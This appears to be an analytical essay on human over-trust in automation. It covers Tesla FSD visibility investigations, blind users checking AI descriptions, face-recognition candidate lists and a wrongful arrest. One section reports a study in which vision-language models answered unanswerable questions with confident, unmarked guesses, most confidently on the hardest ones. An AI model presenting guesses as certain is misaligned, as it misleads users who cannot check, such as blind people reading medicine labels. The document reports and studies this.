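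Stricter monitoring will sometimes alert drivers who are properly checking a mirror, and drivers who get too many such alerts may ignore them. The NTSB also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that set maximum speeds according to what each system can handle. Such limits seem more promising than stricter monitoring because they would address the weakness in the automation directly. A car that can't reliably stop for a stationary vehicle at 75 mph is poorly suited to hands-free driving at that speed, however good its driver monitoring is.

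### When the cameras can't see

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when poor visibility was impairing the cameras and to warn the driver. NHTSA has been investigating whether this software works since October 2024. In March 2026, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes as often the last step before a recall.

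NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the analysis, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either failed to detect common conditions that were impairing the cameras or alerted the driver only just before impact. From Tesla's responses, NHTSA learned of further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent incidents.

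In these conditions, a driver gets no warning only if the cameras miss the vehicle ahead and the software fails to detect that the cameras are impaired. The same low sun can cause both failures, so they can coincide more often than they would if they were independent. The warning may therefore be least reliable when the driver most needs it.

An attentive driver can see that the sun is low or the air is full of dust, but she can't tell how well the cameras are working. She may assume their view is at least as good as hers, especially if the car is still driving normally. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated July 2, suggests that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they were responsible for intervening.

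In the letter, NHTSA also asked Tesla about a 2024 software update that changed the colour of a warning about impaired FSD from red to yellow and removed its chime, and requested the studies behind the decision. The change could make sense if the warning often appeared when nothing was wrong, because drivers would have learned to ignore a loud red version. But a silent yellow warning is easy to miss for someone who has stopped looking at the screen.

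Drivers' expectations also depend on what the company tells them. NHTSA listed 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asked whether each implied more capability than the system has. Musk had written that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and Tesla that it can drive in whiteouts. When a user asked whether he could text while using FSD, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Tesla's website says that FSD "Drives for You" and mentions the need for active supervision in a footnote in smaller print. A driver who relaxed in fog after reading such statements would be over-trusting the car, but Tesla would be partly at fault.

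According to Jalopnik, Musk defended Tesla's use of cameras alone on the grounds that vision had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier, and that people also drive with eyes and a brain. The first argument could be right, because a car with two kinds of sensor needs a way to resolve conflicting readings. The second is weaker, since people also crash in glare and fog. Tesla said in April 2025 that a technique it calls direct photon counting had eliminated the problem with glare. It had started work on an update to its visibility warnings in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. NHTSA reports that, by Tesla's own analysis, this update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

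Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on August 12. As of early December 2026, there was no sign of a recall or an end to the investigation.

Meanwhile, another crash had raised doubts about Tesla's driver monitoring. On October 13, a Tesla drove through a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was on. Tesla uses a cabin camera to check that drivers are watching the road, but its manual says this monitoring won't activate in poor light, when something covers the camera, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. If the driver's account is true, the car's vision and its driver monitoring both failed, as in San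 Antonio.

Tesla has tried to fix a similar problem before. In December 2023 it recalled about two million cars because the controls on Autopilot, its simpler system, were insufficient to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but issued a software update with more prominent alerts and extra checks on drivers. Digital Trends points out that delivering an update to nearly every car doesn't show that the update works. In April 2024 NHTSA began to examine whether this one did, after crashes in cars that already had it.

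### What crash rates show

Tesla's best argument is that cars using FSD crash less. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports the company's figures for North America, which put cars with FSD on at 5.1 to 5.7 million miles per collision serious enough to set off an airbag. Tesla puts the US average at about 699,000 miles, which would make driving with FSD more than seven times safer. However, the average American car is older than a Tesla and has fewer safety features. Teslas that people drove by hand with features such as automatic emergency braking went about 2.1 million miles between such collisions, so cars using FSD went about 2.4 to 2.7 times as far.

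This is still a large difference, and a few terrible crashes are not a reason to dismiss it. But it doesn't show that FSD itself is safer than a human driver. People may use FSD more on easy roads and in good weather, and the figures measure FSD together with the person supervising it. When a driver grabs the wheel in time to prevent a collision, no crash is recorded. The figures are therefore some evidence for using FSD with supervision, but almost none for paying less attention.

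An average can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose people have 250 serious crashes in 525 million miles driven by hand, and 100 in the same distance with FSD. These totals match Tesla's comparison. Suppose also that 1% of the miles in each case are in glare, fog or dust, and that people driving by hand crash at the same rate in all conditions, so 2.5 of their crashes happen in poor visibility. If 25 of the 100 FSD crashes happened there, FSD would be ten times as dangerous as driving by hand in those conditions and still look two and a half times safer overall. The poor-visibility figures are invented, but the real ones would help a driver know when to watch most closely.

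Crash counts are even harder to interpret than rates. Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report serious crashes in which partial automation was active within 30 seconds of impact. ClubAlfa's *Guida autonoma, Tesla segnala gli incidenti mortali e poi censura quasi tutto*, which draws on an investigation by the news site Electrek, says that Tesla has filed 85% of these reports, or nearly 4,000. Tesla's customers drive far more miles with automation on than other companies' customers do, so the count doesn't show that its system is the most dangerous.

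Other companies may also fail to hear about crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an internet forum that Ford's staff monitor. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, from the NTSB's investigators. The NTSB concluded that the federal database probably doesn't include all such crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly, and the regulator believes Tesla could have under-reported crashes as a result.

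Even a complete list of crashes would not show which ones the automation caused. Hill and Parkinson (2026) write in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that an investigation identified three more fatal US crashes in which Autopilot or FSD was reportedly on. The driver may have been relying on the system too much, or the system may have had nothing to do with the crash. Reading what happened would help outsiders judge, but ClubAlfa says that Tesla withholds the description in 99.9% of its reports as confidential business information.

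### How blind people find errors

The driver in San Antonio had evidence straight ahead of him that the car was wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues would probably call his mistake weak automation bias, since he failed to consult evidence within easy reach. A blind person who follows a wrong description often has no such evidence. By the researchers' definition, she then shows no automation bias, though she may still over-trust the app.

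Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, tested how well blind people notice such mistakes. Of their 12 participants, aged 32 to 70, three were totally blind, five could perceive light and four were legally blind. Each received 15 groceries at home, such as Coke and Diet Coke, dill and oregano, and several kinds of crisps. They photographed one item at a time with an app, which read out a label or said "Don't know" when its confidence was low. They then decided whether the label was right.

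On average, they noticed only about half of the app's errors. When they repeated the task, they decided faster, but the share of errors they noticed did not change significantly. They also became less certain that the labels were right, mainly because the app gave inconsistent answers for similar objects. So they seem to have learned that the app was unreliable in general without getting better at telling which answers were wrong, which is the poor resolution that Lee and See describe.

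With only 12 people and 15 objects, the study is too small to show what share of errors blind people miss in daily life. The participants knew that their job was to find mistakes, so people might miss more outside the study, but they might also miss fewer because they usually know what they have bought and where they put it. The result is still plausible. Hong and Kacorri cite an earlier finding that people without visual cues overlook more than half of speech recognition errors, and that study included both sighted and blind people. This suggests that the difficulty comes largely from having no easy way to check.

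Some of the 12 said in interviews that they didn't find it hard to identify errors. They may be right, but people can misjudge this because they never hear about the errors they missed. Someone who notices five mistakes in a month and overlooks another five will remember an app that made five mistakes, all of them easy to catch.

Blind people have ways to check AI descriptions. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, interviewed 26 regular users of such apps, 25 of them totally blind (some with light perception). The interviewees tried the apps in familiar places where a mistake would not matter, used their other senses, asked sighted people when it seemed worthwhile, and compared answers from different apps and devices. Participants in Hong and Kacorri's study also used context and took several photographs, turning the object or the camera to show another side.

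These methods catch some mistakes better than others. Dill and oregano smell different, so a cook can correct a wrong label by opening the jar. But cans of Coke and Diet Coke feel the same, and a sign across the street is too far away to touch or smell.

A second photograph helps if the first was blurred or showed the back of the packet. If an app is wrong about 20% of photographs, and its mistakes in two photographs of the same thing are independent, both will be wrong only 4% of the time. But if the app is wrong because two products look alike, it will probably repeat the mistake, and the matching answers will make the mistake more convincing. Turning the object is therefore a better check than taking the same picture again. Checking with a second app confirms less than it seems to if both apps use the same model, but comparing descriptions from several models can reveal uncertainty that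 a single description doesn't show.

Trying an app on familiar things has a similar limit. A user who tests it on a cereal box in her own kitchen may learn little about how it handles a form with a complicated layout or a label in another language. Alharbi and colleagues report that apps had trouble with both, and they cite an estimate that commercial software reads printed English with 99% accuracy but printed Arabic with less than 75%. An Arabic speaker who had tested an app only on English labels would trust it too much with Arabic ones.

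Interviewees disagreed about whether apps should give confidence ratings. Some thought ratings would save time because they could quickly disregard a doubtful answer. Others felt listening to more information would interrupt what they were doing. Someone who hears the output has to wait for the app to read the rating aloud, while a sighted person can ignore a number in the corner of a screen.

### Descriptions that hide a guess

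Vision-language models have made these apps much more useful, because people can now get a full description and ask follow-up questions. But they have also made it harder to tell when a description is uncertain, whereas the app in Hong and Kacorri's study at least gave "Don't know" as an answer.

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026) examines how people use the newer apps. In the study, 20 people (13 blind and seven with low vision) used an app called VisionPal for two weeks. They could ask the app follow-up questions, and they filled in a short survey after each use.

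*Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives early results from what appears to be the same study. The study collected 553 diary entries, and the paper analyses 60 of them, from six participants. On average, these participants rated the descriptions 3.75 out of 5 for trustworthiness and 4.15 for satisfaction. They also trusted the app in high-stakes situations, such as when getting advice on a dose of medicine.

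A rating of 3.75 doesn't seem to indicate unquestioning trust, and ratings can't show over-trust unless they are compared with how often the descriptions were right. But trust seems to have grown. Alharbi and colleagues cite an earlier diary study of an AI that described scenes, in which people generally didn't trust the descriptions. The increase is probably partly because newer models are more accurate and partly because their fluent, detailed answers are more persuasive.

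*When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) describes a study by researchers in Copenhagen and Edinburgh that tested whether AI models indicate when they can't answer. The researchers first surveyed 106 people to find out what blind and visually impaired people need from AI tools. They then gave 13 freely available models tasks based on the answers, such as reading packaging and Braille, recognising assistive devices and answering questions about short videos. They deliberately included some pictures and videos that contained too little information for a reliable answer.

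The models did best on simple questions about clear pictures. On harder questions, they often filled gaps with plausible guesses without marking them as guesses. Anders Søgaard, one of the lead researchers, says that the most difficult questions received the most confident answers. If so, users who trusted answers more when they sounded confident would do worse than users who ignored the tone. The researchers presented the study in 2025, and newer models may well do better, especially at reading.

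An app that describes photographs for blind people gives fewer wrong answers if it says "Don't know" when a photograph is unclear. Suppose, for illustration, that a user asks 100 questions. Eighty of her photographs are clear, and the app answers 95% of those correctly. The other 20 are unclear, and it gets half of them right by guessing. If it always answers, she gets 14 wrong answers and can't tell them from the rest. If it declines to answer about the unclear photographs, she gets four wrong answers but has to retake 20 photographs. A sighted person might find that annoying, since she could have spotted many of the mistakes at a glance, but a blind person would probably accept the extra work when the question is about medicine.

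### Finding the way on foot

Recognition errors are harder to handle in the street. A blind person can photograph a tin as often as she likes, but a description of a crossing may be out of date by the time the app has read it out. If the app mentions no obstacle, she may also assume there is none, when the camera may have been pointed too high to capture it.

Hong and Kacorri cite research in which minor mistakes by navigation systems left blind people frustrated and disoriented, even when they were a few metres from their destination. A sighted person who arrives at the wrong end of a building can see the entrance and walk to it, but a blind person may not know which direction it is in.

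How much people mind a mistake depends on its consequences. Alharbi and colleagues describe a study of indoor navigation by Abdolrahmani and colleagues, in which blind people accepted errors that carried little risk but not those that could embarrass them, such as a mislabelled toilet door. The participants reduced the risk by asking sighted people and using their mobility skills. This scepticism is sensible and proportionate, because a white cane or the sound of traffic gives evidence that doesn't depend on the camera. These checks are limited, since people can use a cane to confirm that there is a kerb but not to identify the street.

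The Copenhagen and Edinburgh researchers did not test real-time navigation, which could be harder for models than answering questions about a still picture, so their results are not evidence that a model can safely guide someone across a road. A model that guesses the text on a blurred label might also guess the colour of a traffic light, and the user would have much less time to check.

### The case for relying on the app

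Blind people have good reasons to use these apps despite the errors. Many of Hong and Kacorri's participants preferred to check photographs and find mistakes themselves rather than ask a sighted person. Services that connect users to a human helper are generally better at complex tasks, but Alharbi and colleagues note that they can take time or cost money. An app can read a letter immediately, at any hour, without the user having to show it to anyone.

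It is therefore fair to compare the app with what the person would have done without it. Suppose she has two medicine boxes that feel identical and nobody to ask. If she picks one at random, she will be wrong half the time, so an app that is wrong one time in ten is much better. It would be unreasonable to call this over-reliance just because a sighted person could have read the label.

But the app is only the best option if she has to decide immediately. One wrong box in ten is far too many for a drug that could harm her, so it may be well worth calling a pharmacist or waiting until a neighbour comes home. She could also put a braille sticker on each box when somebody has confirmed what is in it, and then she wouldn't need the app to tell them apart.

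## Face recognition searches: how people judge the list of candidates

A blind person who doubts an app's description of a photograph often has no easy way to check it, while someone reviewing a face search has both photographs and can usually compare them for as long as she likes. She may still be unable to tell whether they show the same person, so her check can be much less reliable than it seems.

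The reviewer starts with a probe image, a picture of the unknown person, often from a security camera. The software compares it with a gallery and returns a candidate list. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, describe the system Italian police use, which searches more than 10 million images and always returns 50 candidates, ranked by similarity, each with a percentage. An officer looks through them four or eight at a time and can click on any face to see it beside the probe image. She goes through the whole list before picking one candidate or none. Some lists are much longer. Argueta and colleagues mention a Michigan State Police search that returned 243 faces. The examiner chose the ninth, and police then wrongly arrested that man.

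### Why strangers are hard to match

People easily recognise friends and celebrities in photographs, but they often make mistakes when deciding whether two photographs show the same stranger. They have seen a familiar face tired, laughing and in bad light, so they know how much it can vary. With a stranger, they can't tell whether a difference between two pictures comes from the person or the camera. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, put the usual error rate for comparing two faces at 10% to 20% in ideal conditions, even among people who do it for a living.

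Practice alone doesn't seem to improve face matching. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. They did no better than students at matching faces, and long-serving officers did no better than newer ones. Officers who accept the wrong person seldom find out, which may explain why experience didn't help.

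### How software makes the task harder

Candidate lists are even harder to judge. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on lists like those the Australian Passport Office used to detect fraud. When someone applied for a passport, the software searched existing photographs for the same face under another name. The researchers took real applications and used the software to find the eight most similar faces among more than a million passport holders. In half the lists, they replaced the least similar of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. They also shuffled the faces, so the software's ranking could not guide anyone's choice.

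Each person judged 180 lists, with 18 seconds for each. Untrained participants were right 47.6% of the time. Passport staff who checked such lists daily as part of their job were right 48.1% of the time, and seven specialist examiners were right 69.1% of the time. Since the applicant was missing from half of the lists, someone who always answered "none of them" would have scored 50% without catching any fraud.

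One cause was that the applicants had aged. In a similar first experiment, the two photographs of each adult were nearly ten years apart on average. But ageing can't explain why people also did badly when the applicant was not on the list at all. In those cases, the software had selected eight strangers from a million because they looked like the applicant. A search removes nearly all the people a reviewer could easily rule out and leaves the few she might mistake for the person she is looking for.

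Another of White's results fits this explanation. People were correct 52.3% of the time with applicants who were not white and 48.1% of the time with white applicants, although viewers usually find faces of other races harder. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had many more potential lookalikes to choose from for white applicants. The researchers had not set out to test this, so the result is only suggestive.

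Better software can make the reviewer's job harder. Argueta and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Clothier and colleagues that compared lists from older and newer algorithms. The newer algorithms were more accurate, but their lists contained more faces that were easy to confuse, and examiners were worse both at finding the right person and at rejecting lists that did not include that person. In an earlier experiment by Heyer and colleagues, Australian government examiners judged lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces. With longer lists, they made more false identifications and found the right person less often. A longer list is more likely to include the culprit, but these errors offset some of that advantage.

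A stricter threshold has a similar effect. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained people pairs of faces that four commercial algorithms had falsely matched. They grouped the pairs by score. Pairs in the lowest group would pass a threshold that allows one false match per 1,000 comparisons, but not one that allows one per 10,000. Pairs in the highest group would pass at one per 100,000, but not at one per million. People accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the lowest group and 21% in the highest. The share they accepted also varied nearly twofold between algorithms that were about equally accurate, so a police force might do well to ask how easily people can spot a product's mistakes, as well as how many it makes.

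A stricter threshold still leaves fewer false matches after review. A million comparisons between different people would produce 1,000 false matches at the loosest of these thresholds but only ten at a threshold of one per 100,000. At the rates in the experiment, reviewers would accept more than 80 of the thousand and about two of the ten. Most of that reduction comes from the strict threshold, and the reviewer contributes less than she would with a loose one. She may also reject correct matches. Edakoth's participants rejected a third of the pairs that did show the same person, although the researchers had chosen difficult pairs.

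### What a "same person" label does

Edakoth's participants did not see a verdict from the software, but reviewers often do. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested the effect of showing one. They asked 376 volunteers to compare 12 pairs of faces. Some saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from a computer or from another human. For each pair, half of the people shown labels saw one label and half saw the opposite, so the labels gave no real information.

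When the faces belonged to different people, volunteers wrongly judged 25% of the pairs labelled "same person" to be a match, compared with 17% of those labelled "different people" and 19% of those without labels. When the faces belonged to the same person, volunteers correctly judged 72% of the pairs labelled "same person" to be a match, compared with 66% of those labelled "different people".

There are two ways a label could cause this. It might distract people, so that they look less carefully and become worse at telling faces apart, or it might change how much likeness they require before they say "same". Signal detection theory, a standard method in the study of perception, separates the two:

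**Sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)**

**Criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]**

*H* is the share of same-person pairs that people accept, and *F* is the share of different-person pairs they accept. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity measures how well people tell the two kinds of pair apart. The criterion measures how alike two faces must look for people to accept them, and a higher value means people are stricter.

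Sensitivity was 1.24 with the "same" label and 1.38 with the "different" label, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The criterion fell clearly, from 0.27 with the "different" label to 0.05 with the "same" label. So people could see the differences between the faces about equally well with either label, but the "same" label lowered their threshold, making them readier to overlook those differences. The effect was moderate, with an average shift of 0.39 of a step on the seven-point scale that volunteers used. The paper's summary describes the shift as a full step, which was true only near the middle of the scale. Labels from a computer and from a human had almost the same effect, as in most of the experiments on planes, faces and medical images.

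People can reasonably accept a weaker likeness when a usually accurate system has reported a match, and the volunteers had no way of knowing that these labels were worthless. But a false match carries the same label as a correct one, and the two people it shows really do look alike. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, found that people generally did better on pairs the system had marked as unresolved than on pairs with a wrong label, so it is apparently harder to overrule a wrong label than to judge the faces without one.

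### Scores, rank and biographical details

The order and scores of a candidate list suggest a verdict, even though the list doesn't state one. The first good evidence that this affects experts came from fingerprint searches. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, describe a 2012 experiment in which Dror and colleagues shuffled the results of fingerprint database searches before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top of the list and declared it a match more often, whether or not it was one.

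Stewart and Kukucka ran a similar experiment with faces and 149 members of the public. Each person did two simulated searches, with a real surveillance picture as the probe image and three candidates, none of whom was the culprit. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84 in one search and life stories in the other. Participants rated how similar each candidate looked to the culprit, from 1 to 7, and then picked one candidate or none. The last column below gives each candidate's share of the picks, excluding people who picked none.

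| What the screen said about the candidate | Average similarity rating | Share of picks |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes, recently paroled | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| Already in prison at the time of the crime | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the US Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The scores changed how similar people said the faces were, but had no detectable effect on whom they picked. This is odd, because people would be expected to pick the face they rated highest. Perhaps they based their ratings partly on the number on the screen and their final choice more on the faces. The scores may also have had a small effect on choices that the experiment missed. Only 110 people picked anyone in that search, so the true share who would pick the candidate with the top score could plausibly be as high as 43%.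 The candidate with the 98 was also always listed first, so the higher ratings may be due to position as much as to the number.

The life stories had nearly the opposite effect. They changed the ratings only slightly, but the man with similar convictions got about half of the picks. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that a story may be more persuasive than a number. But most participants were white, and the candidates with stories were Black while those with scores were white, so participants may have found the faces in the second search harder to compare. Some participants also read carelessly. A quarter of those who picked someone chose the man who, according to the screen, was in prison when the crime happened, perhaps because they noticed the prison sentence but missed the dates.

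A detective may have good reason to look into a man with similar convictions, but his record is not evidence that his face matches the picture. If the record sways the reviewer, and the detective then treats the match and the record as two separate reasons to suspect him, she has counted the record twice. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes a fingerprint service that keeps names and other irrelevant details off its candidate list but still shows examiners the score. If Stewart and Kukucka's results hold up, those details are more harmful than the score.

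The most worrying result is that most participants picked one of the three innocent men, 73.8% in the search with scores and 56.8% in the search with stories. The scores and stories themselves had little to do with this. The police already know that most of the people in a line-up are innocent, so a witness who picks one of them does no harm, but any wrong pick from a candidate list could harm an innocent person.

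Naser and colleagues also found no clear effect of scores on choices. They had 180 people look at a face for five seconds and then search for it in lists of 50, modelled on the Italian police system. Some saw similarity percentages, some saw them but were told to ignore them, and some saw none. The percentages made no significant difference to accuracy. When the right person was not on the list, people still picked somebody 28% of the time if the faces were in a grid and about 40% of the time in the other layouts.

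However, each combination of layout and instructions had only 20 people. Among those who saw one face at a time, wrong picks from lists without the right person rose from 24% without percentages to 44% with them, and to 52% when people were told to ignore the percentages. There was no such rise in the grid. These differences could be chance, but the experiment is too small to show that percentages are harmless. It was also partly a memory test, although participants could call up the original face for comparison.

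### Working with an accurate system

Random scores and labels are a good way to detect bias, but a real system is usually right, and people should often follow it. Kokje and colleagues therefore used the actual output of an algorithm that correctly judged 92.9% of the face pairs in their study. They ran three experiments and published their plans in advance.

In the first, 94 people judged pairs of faces with and without the algorithm's verdict. They saw an accuracy figure of 95%, a figure of 70%, or no figure, though the algorithm's real accuracy stayed the same. People did better with the algorithm than without it when they saw the 95% figure or no figure. With the 70% figure, the improvement narrowly missed statistical significance. But people's scores were 19.3 percentage points lower when the algorithm was wrong than when it was right. Part of this gap probably comes from the faces,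 since a pair that an algorithm misjudges may well be hard for a person too. The stated accuracy made no clear difference to how well people rejected the algorithm's mistakes.

The second experiment, with 78 people, varied how many of the pairs showed different people, from half down to one in 20. Mismatches are rare at a border, where most travellers carry their own passports. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, but people became more inclined to answer "match" when mismatches were rare. The third experiment, with 75 people, added a similarity percentage to the algorithm's verdict. Scores rose by about one percentage point and people felt more certain, but they were no better at rejecting wrong verdicts. The percentages for these wrong verdicts were mostly close to the algorithm's cut-off, which could have served as a warning, but participants may not have known where the cut-off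 was.

On average, people with the algorithm's help did not beat the algorithm alone in any of the experiments. Some individuals did, including 40 of the 94 in the first experiment when they saw no accuracy figure. But 30 of the 94 also beat it without help, so many of these people were probably already good at matching faces.

In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) found the same shortfall and attributed it both to people overturning correct decisions and to people letting errors through, so under-reliance is part of the problem. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) gave people the output of a system that was right about every pair, but no participant matched its accuracy. People who saw only the system's verdict were as accurate as those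 who saw its similarity score, but they tended to answer "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs.

If every mistake were equally bad, these results would favour letting the software decide alone when the photographs are clear. But in police work a false match can do far more damage than a missed one, so a reviewer who catches even some false matches may be worth having, even if she also rejects some correct ones.

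Reviewers also have trouble telling a good system from a bad one when the faces are hard to match. In *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) asked people to judge 30 pairs of faces, showed them a machine's suggestion after each answer, and let them change it. The machine was right 95%, 50% or 5% of the time. On ordinary pairs, the best machine raised average accuracy from 71% to 80%, and the worst lowered it from 64% to 61%. On hard pairs, the best machine raised accuracy from 58% to 65%, but the worst lowered it from 54% to 38%.

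On hard pairs, people lost more from terrible advice than they gained from excellent advice. They would have scored 95% if they had always accepted the best machine's suggestions, so they must have rejected most of its corrections. Afterwards, people who had judged ordinary pairs rated the more accurate machines as more useful, while those who had judged hard pairs rated all the machines about the same. This makes sense because, without feedback, people mainly spot a machine's mistakes by judging the faces correctly themselves. Each group had only 20 people, and a machine that is wrong 95% of the time is unrealistic, so the exact figures matter less than the difference between ordinary and hard pairs.

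### Examiners and super-recognisers

Some people are much better at this work than average. Scores among White's passport staff and examiners ranged from 20% to 85%. The best performers include trained forensic examiners and *super-recognisers*, people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023), Towler, Dunn and colleagues gave seven super-recognisers a candidate-list test like White's. They scored 76%, compared with 69% for forensic examiners and 46% for students. With groups this small, the gap between the super-recognisers and the examiners could be chance, but both scored far higher than the students.

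In *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) found that examiners used the whole range of a seven-point scale and agreed with one another more, whereas super-recognisers mostly gave very confident answers. In both groups, the more confident people tended to be more accurate. An examiner's "probably" may therefore be more useful to a detective than it sounds, because examiners also say "certainly" when they are sure.

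The examiners in White's study did better than the other participants mainly because they picked fewer wrong faces. When the applicant was on the list, they missed him about as often as the others did. Avoiding wrong matches is a valuable skill in police work, but it isn't clear whether the examiners' advantage comes from training. People who are good at matching faces may also be more likely to become examiners and stay in the job.

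Being accurate also doesn't necessarily protect an examiner from a misleading score. White's study could not test this because its lists were in random order, and Dror's fingerprint examiners were experts too. Stewart and Kukucka say researchers still need to find out whether training and experience make users of face recognition more or less prone to bias.

Most of the other experiments used members of the public or students, which may be less of a weakness than it appears because many real users are untrained too. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 US government report which found that only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training, and that untrained users at seven agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches. A bigger concern is that many of the experiments used clear, front-facing pictures, and several asked about one pair of faces at a time, whereas a detective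 may have a dim still from a shop camera and dozens of lookalikes. The detective would probably make more mistakes than these participants did, and might also rely more on the software, as Estévez-Almenzar's participants did when the faces were hard to tell apart.

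## From a face match to an arrest

An innocent man whom a reviewer picks from a candidate list has not yet come to any harm, and a detective who looks into him may rule him out the same day. The danger is that the match will pass through several people, each treating it as more certain than the last one did. In the United States, an analyst typically sends a name to a detective, who shows a witness a photo line-up and then asks a judge for an arrest warrant. The judge must find *probable cause*, a reasonable basis for believing that this person committed the crime, and usually has little evidence beyond the detective's sworn statement.

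### Robert Dillon's arrest

Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, went through all of these steps. The fullest account is the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and a New York law firm filed for him in federal court. It gives only his side but quotes police records at several points.

Shortly before midnight on November 2, 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach asked a girl under 12 whether she wanted to leave with him. She said no and called her mother, and he left. The next morning, an officer watched the security footage and took two photographs of the screen with his phone. The photographs were low-resolution and showed the man's face at an angle and partly in shadow. The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, then spoke to the restaurant's manager, who had been on duty that night. She had been too busy to hear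 everything the man said to the girl, but she described him as a regular customer she had seen several times.

O'Connell searched booking photographs and the local sex offender register, found no match, and sent pictures of the man to neighbouring forces. Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied on December 15. According to O'Connell's notes, the pictures had "revealed a 93% match on facial features to Robert Dwayne Dillon". Dillon's lawyers believe Walters searched with the phone photographs, or images no better, and did not tell O'Connell how many other candidates the search had returned.

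O'Connell called Dillon the same afternoon. Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and mentioned a scar running from his hairline to his nose. As Dillon remembers it, O'Connell replied that he was convinced it was him. The complaint alleges that O'Connell never recorded the call in the case file.

In January 2024, another officer showed the manager six photographs, including Dillon's, first one at a time and then all together. She chose Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. Two days later, an analyst checked the county's licence-plate cameras for Dillon's two vehicles and found no sign of either from the day before the incident to the day after. This was a reason to keep looking, though it didn't prove him innocent, since the cameras may not cover every road and he could have used another car.

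The police could have looked for more evidence. The man had collected his food without ordering at the counter, so he had probably ordered online or with McDonald's app, which could have recorded his phone number or payment details. Dillon's lawyers believe the police never asked for those records, or for footage of the man's earlier visits. No one showed the photographs to the girl, either.

The case file then has no entries for six months. On July 31, O'Connell applied for a warrant. In his statement, he cited the 93% match and noted that the manager had picked the same man as the software. According to the complaint, he did not mention the phone call, the licence-plate search, the manager's remark about a regular customer or the distance to Dillon's home. A judge signed the warrant the next day.

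A deputy arrested Dillon at his home, in front of his wife, on August 26, 2024. He spent the night in jail and got out by borrowing money and pledging his truck. Prosecutors dropped the charges on October 24. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* reports that his lawyer had given them evidence that Dillon was at work on the day in question.

Dillon sued in June 2026. The arrest and the end of the prosecution are well established, and News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO after AI facial recognition* (2026) draws on body-camera video of the arrest. What O'Connell and Walters knew, and what they failed to do, is less certain. The complaint makes many of these allegations "upon information and belief", meaning that Dillon's lawyers think they are true but do not claim direct knowledge. Dillon also has to persuade a court that O'Connell misled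 the judge deliberately or recklessly, which is harder to show than that O'Connell did his job poorly.

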